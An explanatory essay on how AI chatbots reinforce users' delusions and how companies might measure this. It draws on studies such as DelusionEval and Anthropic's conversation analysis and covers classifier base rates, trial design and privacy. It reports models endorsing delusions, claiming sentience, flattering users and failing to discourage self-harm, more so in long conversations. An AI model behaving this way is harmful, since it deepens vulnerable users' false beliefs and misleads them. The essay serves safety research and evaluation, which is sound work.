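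*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of real conversations. In one, the user's latest message began "Of course." Given that message and the earlier ones, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replied with a map of the "Great Weave" and the beings who keep the multiverse connected. The user's message contains nothing a filter should block, and the reply would be fine in a fantasy game, so only the earlier messages can show whether the user believes the Great Weave is real.

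Weak signs can also add up. Suppose that a mildly affirming reply is 1.1 times as common in conversations that feed a delusion as in harmless ones. One such reply is almost no evidence of anything. But if one user in 10,000 is a true case, a run of 100 such replies would change the odds from 1 in 9,999 to

1.1¹⁰⁰ / 9,999 ≈ 13,781 / 9,999 ≈ 1.4 to 1,

which is a probability of 58%. This treats each reply as independent evidence. Replies in the same conversation tend to resemble each other, so the real increase would be smaller, and sceptical replies would lower the odds. Still, a filter that judges each reply separately would let all 100 through.

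Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. OpenAI makes the same point about violence, where a single message can look harmless even when the whole conversation does not.

### Tests before release

The best-known test uses single messages. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a standard interview for people at risk of psychosis to write 79 messages that someone with psychotic symptoms might send. They also wrote 79 ordinary messages of similar length. In August 2025 they gave all 158 to three versions of ChatGPT. Blinded clinicians rated the 474 replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate. The table compares the odds of a worse rating for psychotic messages with those for ordinary ones.

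| Version | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Auto (paid) | 9 | 4 to 21 |
| GPT-4o (paid) | 14 | 6 to 37 |
| Free version | 43 | 18 to 113 |

An odds ratio of 43 means that the odds of a bad reply were 43 times as high, but bad replies were less than 43 times as common. If 5% of replies to ordinary messages fell short, the odds would be 1 to 19. Multiplying by 43 gives about 2.3 to 1, or 69%, so bad replies would be about 14 times as common. Another analysis of the same ratings, which combined the three versions, gives an odds ratio of 26 for the free version. GPT-5 Auto did significantly better than the free version, but the intervals for the two paid versions overlap too much to rank them.

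Messages that expressed grandiosity received worse replies than those that expressed delusions. This result was exploratory, but it fits the many recorded cases in which people believed they had a mission or had made a great discovery.

Shen and colleagues tested one message and one reply at a time, so a chatbot that starts reinforcing delusions only after 300 messages would have passed. They also ran the tests before OpenAI changed ChatGPT's replies in October 2025. They used one rating to cover several skills, but according to Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026), they plan to judge separately whether a reply recognises psychosis, avoids reinforcing it, treats it as urgent and offers sources of help.

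DelusionEval tests models on 677 stretches of real dialogue, averaging about 19 messages each, which Moore, Mock and colleagues took from the chat logs of 18 of the 19 users in the earlier study. Only 589 stretches are distinct, because some are used to test more than one behaviour. At each user message, the model under test received the real conversation so far and wrote its own reply. GPT-5.1 judged the reply, and the researchers then discarded it and continued with the original conversation. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour in the stretches chosen to test for it.

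| Model | Endorses a delusion | Misrepresents itself as sentient | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot replies | 85 | 81 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 45 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 14 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 24 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 27 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 56 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 | 50 | 37 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62 | 66 | 37 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 11 | 6 |

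The original replies look so bad partly because the researchers picked parts of conversations where the chatbot had misbehaved. GPT-4o wrote about two-thirds of those replies, but it endorsed delusions much less often when given the same conversations again. The fairer comparison is between GPT-4o's second attempt and GPT-5.4, where the endorsement rate fell from 37% to 1%. Moore and colleagues advise against ranking companies because their models came out at different times.

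No single score can summarise these results. The small Qwen model rarely endorsed delusions, but it also hardly ever discouraged self-harm. The sycophancy scores also need careful interpretation because they count all praise, including a model's congratulations to a user who wrote that they had been sober for 30 days.

The most important result is that the length of a conversation affects what the chatbot says. When the researchers put 350 earlier messages in front of each stretch of conversation, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. For GPT-5.4, each additional 100 messages also raised the rate of delusional behaviours by about 4 percentage points, even after adjusting for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. A short test therefore makes a model look safer than it will be in a long conversation.

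In DelusionEval, the user never answers the new model, so the test can't show whether a more sceptical reply at the start would have kept the conversation from going so far. The new model also has to continue from another chatbot's replies, which it might never have written itself, and it lacks the memory that real products use. The test doesn't account for time either, and twenty messages can take ten minutes or a whole night. But a full run cost only $34 to $228, so a company could run the test before every release, using much longer conversations of its own.

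### What companies have counted

OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of the rate of psychosis or mania among its users still seems to be its latest. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February but gave no new rate. An article from April, excerpted in Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026), still cited 0.07%. If the rate hasn't changed, it would now amount to about 630,000 people a week.

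OpenAI's figure of 0.07% counts users flagged by a classifier for what they wrote, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. It includes a man who was ill for years before he opened an account, and another whom ChatGPT persuaded to see a doctor. It leaves out a woman who became manic after several nights of programming with ChatGPT but never wrote anything strange. It may also include many healthy people. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.05% of healthy users, most of the 0.07% would be mistakes. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures a great deal.

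Errors of this kind can also make heavy use look dangerous. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000. A healthy person who sends 20 messages a week has a 0.02% chance of a false flag that week, while a healthy person who sends 2,000 has about a 2% chance. The heavy user would wrongly seem about a hundred times as likely to be psychotic.

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined the replies as well as the users, in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as coding help, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. It found severe "reality distortion potential", meaning that Claude confirmed a delusional belief or made up information, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The problem was mostly flattering agreement with what users already believed.

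That 0.076% is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness in a given week, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which the replies could mislead someone, whether or not that person was ill.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had taken on a false belief, such as telling Claude that it had opened their eyes, or ending a relationship because of the belief. They found these signs in 0.048% of conversations. According to Anthropic's figures, about 0.48% of conversations had moderate or severe potential, so roughly one in ten of those showed signs of an effect. Sharma and colleagues think the true number is probably higher, because people don't always come back to report what they did. But some users may have held the belief before they started, in which case Claude misled fewer people.

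More than 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate and severe), because "moderate" counts as close enough to "severe".

The study also shows why user ratings are a bad way to monitor delusions. Someone convinced of a delusion has no reason to complain about the chatbot that confirmed it, and people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept rating their conversations favourably. By contrast, people who appeared to have sent messages Claude wrote for them, and often regretted it, gave lower ratings than average.

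Most groups of conversations with reality distortion escalated. But the researchers had only single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether the same people kept coming back or whether their beliefs lasted.

### Why most alarms would be false

Classifiers make many mistakes when they search for something rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 users are developing an AI-linked delusion, and that a classifier has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of the true cases) and 99% specificity (it leaves 99% of the other users unflagged).

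| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,089 flags, only 90 (0.9%) are correct. If the company alerted a relative or the police each time, it would raise 111 false alarms for each correct one. Even if 0.07% of users were true cases, only about 6% of the flags would be correct.

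A company could have people check the flags. At ten minutes each, the 10,089 flags from only a million users would take one reviewer 42 working weeks. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, OpenAI has only a few people to read disturbing messages, and they already can't keep up.

A second test would help more if it relied on different information. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. Applied to the flagged users, it would keep 81 true cases and about 100 false ones, so 45% of the remaining flags would be right. Two classifiers that read the same messages would tend to make the same mistakes, but a classifier and a record of lost sleep should do so less often. Monitoring both content and medium would therefore be useful, though requiring both flags would miss people like the Danish student,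 who slept normally.

Flags that are almost always wrong can still justify small changes. If 10,089 people get somewhat more careful replies, the 9,999 who didn't need them lose little.

Flags can also reveal trends, but less easily than it seems. If the number of true cases among a million users doubled to 200, flags would increase from 10,089 to 10,178, a difference that chance alone could produce. Among 900 million users, the same doubling would add about 80,000 flags, which chance is unlikely to explain. But a rise in the rate of false flags from 1% to 1.01%, perhaps because of a popular television series about simulated worlds, would add about as many. Comparing two randomly chosen groups at the same time is safer, since the series would affect both equally.

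### A trial that could separate the causes

A trial could combine the two changes that earlier experiments made separately. It would randomly assign people to their usual chatbot or one that questions unfounded claims and, independently, to unlimited use or a pause between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., making four groups. Nobody would get a more dangerous chatbot than the one they already use.

The pause must not restart the conversation, because a restart would change the chatbot's replies as well as the hours. The researchers would also have to read samples from long conversations to check that the sceptical chatbot was still sceptical after several hundred messages.

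Monitoring should measure outcomes outside the chat. People whose chatbot use is paused would write fewer messages and so get fewer flags, even if they were no healthier. People given a sceptical chatbot might learn to keep their beliefs to themselves. A clinician who doesn't know whether a person had the pause or the sceptical chatbot could interview them about their beliefs, a wrist monitor could record their sleep, and hospital records could show who relapsed.

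AI-linked delusions are too rare to measure in a trial of ordinary users. If one person in 10,000 develops one each year, researchers would need about 470,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that a change had halved the rate. Only a company working with national health records could run a trial that large.

A trial among people who have recovered from a psychosis could be much smaller. Suppose that 30% would relapse within a year and that one of the changes reduces this to 20%. About 600 people in total would be enough to test both changes, because everyone counts in both comparisons. The researchers would need about 2,400 to detect an interaction of the same size, in which the effect of the pause depends on the replies. They would also have to find out who was using another chatbot during the pause. The results might not apply to people who have never been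 psychotic.

The company should say in advance what it will do with the results. The New York Times reports that the trial by MIT and OpenAI gave safety researchers the idea of nudging people to take breaks. Some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Their criticism was reasonable, but the company dropped an idea that was easy to implement and returned to it only months later, after reports of serious harm.

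### What doctors could ask and report

Shen and colleagues recommend that clinicians routinely ask patients about chatbot use. A yes or no is not very informative, so it would help to also ask whether anything felt strange before the long conversations began, at what hours the person used the chatbot, and whether they gave up sleep or company for it. Clinicians could then ask what the chatbot wrote when the patient expressed a doubt, and ask to see that part of the conversation. They should ask everyone with psychosis about chatbot use, including those whose delusions don't involve AI. Otherwise they can't compare users with non-users, which was a weakness of the Vanderbilt records.

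Karthik Sarma at the University of California, San Francisco, hopes to find signs in patients' chat logs that could predict a crisis. López González reports that Sarma suggests companies could use these signs to restrict access or alert parents. But because of the base-rate problem, a sign that appears in most patients' logs could still produce mainly false alarms among millions of healthy users.

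Doctors already report suspected side effects of medicines to regulators without having to prove the medicine caused them. A similar system for chatbots could record the date, the model, the hours of use, the patient's sleep and what happened afterwards. The number of reports would depend on how many doctors had heard of the problem, so the system couldn't measure how common these delusions are. But it could reveal a sudden cluster of cases after an update.

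Companies and doctors each have only part of the information. Fortune (2025) reports that Allan Brooks escaped his delusion with help from Gemini, a rival chatbot. OpenAI could see from its logs that his conversations with ChatGPT changed, but those logs would not include the conversations with Gemini that helped him recover.

Outside researchers can study some company data without reading conversations. In spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) let three research groups ask their own questions about 250,000 or so conversations with Claude. Claude answered each question for every conversation, and the researchers received only categories and percentages. Nobody could check the answers against the conversations, and some badly worded questions produced misleading categories. The process was also slow and expensive. Anthropic could use this method to estimate how often Claude endorses a delusion, but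 percentages can't show whether a particular person later became ill. To learn that, researchers need to link patients' conversations to their medical records, with their consent.

### The cost to privacy

Monitoring could expose things that people have told only a chatbot. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' messages, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. If users expect strangers to read their messages, those who are becoming ill may hide it, and the classifiers would then miss them.

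Monitoring can make matters worse for someone with a delusion of persecution, because their belief that a company is secretly reading their messages may be true. A company that monitors conversations should therefore say so, and say who can see the conversations, in words that a frightened person can understand.

Recording when someone sends messages is less intrusive than reading them, though it still reveals when they sleep. A company could keep these times for a few weeks and use them only to decide when to suggest a break. It should have someone's permission to track their beliefs across months of conversation, as it would with a safety plan.

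The conversations researchers need most are also the hardest to share. For DelusionEval, software replaced names and other identifying details, and eight researchers then checked the 20-message excerpts by hand. They did not release the longer histories because they could not reliably anonymize them.
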